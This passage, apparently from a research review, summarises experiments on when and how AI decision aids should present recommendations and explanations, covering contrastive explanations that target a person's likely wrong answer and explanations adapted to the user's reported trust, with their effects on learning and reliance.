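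The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already reached a first decision. This timing therefore worked partly as a forcing design, without any added delay. Real emergencies have no fixed endpoint, and Mastrianni and colleagues point out that waiting for more information could make a recommendation more accurate but too late to use. They also describe an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure responded faster and about as accurately when they saw the AI's recommendation before making a first decision rather than after.

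### Explanations aimed at the person's likely answer

An explanation can also address the answer the person probably has in mind. If most trainees would call a certain bird a willow warbler, the AI can explain why "chiffchaff" fits better. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters.

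In one case, a retired 62-year-old woman wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A model trained on other people's answers predicts that most people would choose resistance training. The AI suggests pilates and explains that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation is one-sided, as is an ordinary one, which would list everything in favour of pilates, including facts the person already knew.

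Participants first judged five cases alone, then 14 with one kind of support, and then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table gives their accuracy on the last five cases, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Support | Followed wrong advice | Unaided accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 58% | 47% |
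| Comparison with a random alternative | 54% | 41% |
| Person answers first, comparison with that answer | 59% | 43% |

When they later worked alone, people who had read comparisons with the predicted answer did significantly better than people who had read ordinary explanations. This is one of the few results in which people learned from an AI that also gave them the answer. People seemed to learn less from comparisons with a random alternative, but the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.09). Among people who read comparisons with the predicted answer, those who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking reached 52% afterwards, and low scorers reached 42%. Need for cognition made no significant difference this time.

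The same explanations did not help people judge the AI's advice. People who saw them followed wrong advice as often as people who saw ordinary explanations, and were about as accurate when using the AI (56% and 58%). When the AI was wrong, people with any kind of AI support were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

The design of the AI's errors may have contributed. Its wrong suggestion was always the mistake that people were most likely to make, so some would have chosen it without the AI's advice. The explanation compared this suggestion with an even less suitable exercise, so someone could correctly conclude that the AI's suggestion was the better of the two and still choose the wrong exercise.

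Persuasion is another possible cause. Earlier research had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they answer first, but in this study people who answered first still followed it 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that explaining why a person's own answer is inferior may be more persuasive than arguing generally for the AI's answer, and may cancel the benefit of thinking first. This is plausible but untested, because no group answered first and then read an ordinary explanation.

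A design can therefore succeed in the learning setting and fail in the decision setting with the same people. People learned from the comparison how exercises differ, which helped them with new cases, but it did not show them when the AI had chosen badly. Better skills might eventually help people catch the AI's errors, but the experiment could not measure this because the final cases came without advice. People also felt less competent and less in control when the AI criticised an answer they had already given than when they saw the comparison first.

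### Adapting to the person's trust

The drawbacks of slowing people down would be smaller if the AI did so only when they were about to rely on it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

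Trust affected how people used the next piece of advice. When doctors disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was below 5 and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In between, it gave only the answer and its confidence. Supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Showing either kind of explanation every time was generally less helpful. In a separate test, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

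Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used the language model Llama 3.1 to answer the science questions, with 30 people in each group. When people's trust was low or high, adaptive explanations raised the accuracy of their decisions from 58.4% to 67.8% in cases where they had first disagreed with the model. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong advice grew from about 17 to 32 percentage points. This suggests people became better at using the advice, but the groups were small, and the explanations could also have changed how often each person's trust became low or high.

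The method depends on knowing how much the person trusts the AI, which people in these experiments reported after every case. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with reported trust and were poor at detecting when it was very high or low. High trust is also not necessarily a mistake, because a user who rates their trust in a very accurate AI at 9 out of 10 may be judging it well.

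Participants also learned the correct answer after every case, so they could base their trust on the AI's actual performance. Without that feedback, a surveyor's trust might depend on how convincing the explanations sound. A system that gave more supporting reasons whenever trust fell could then raise trust even if its advice did not deserve it.
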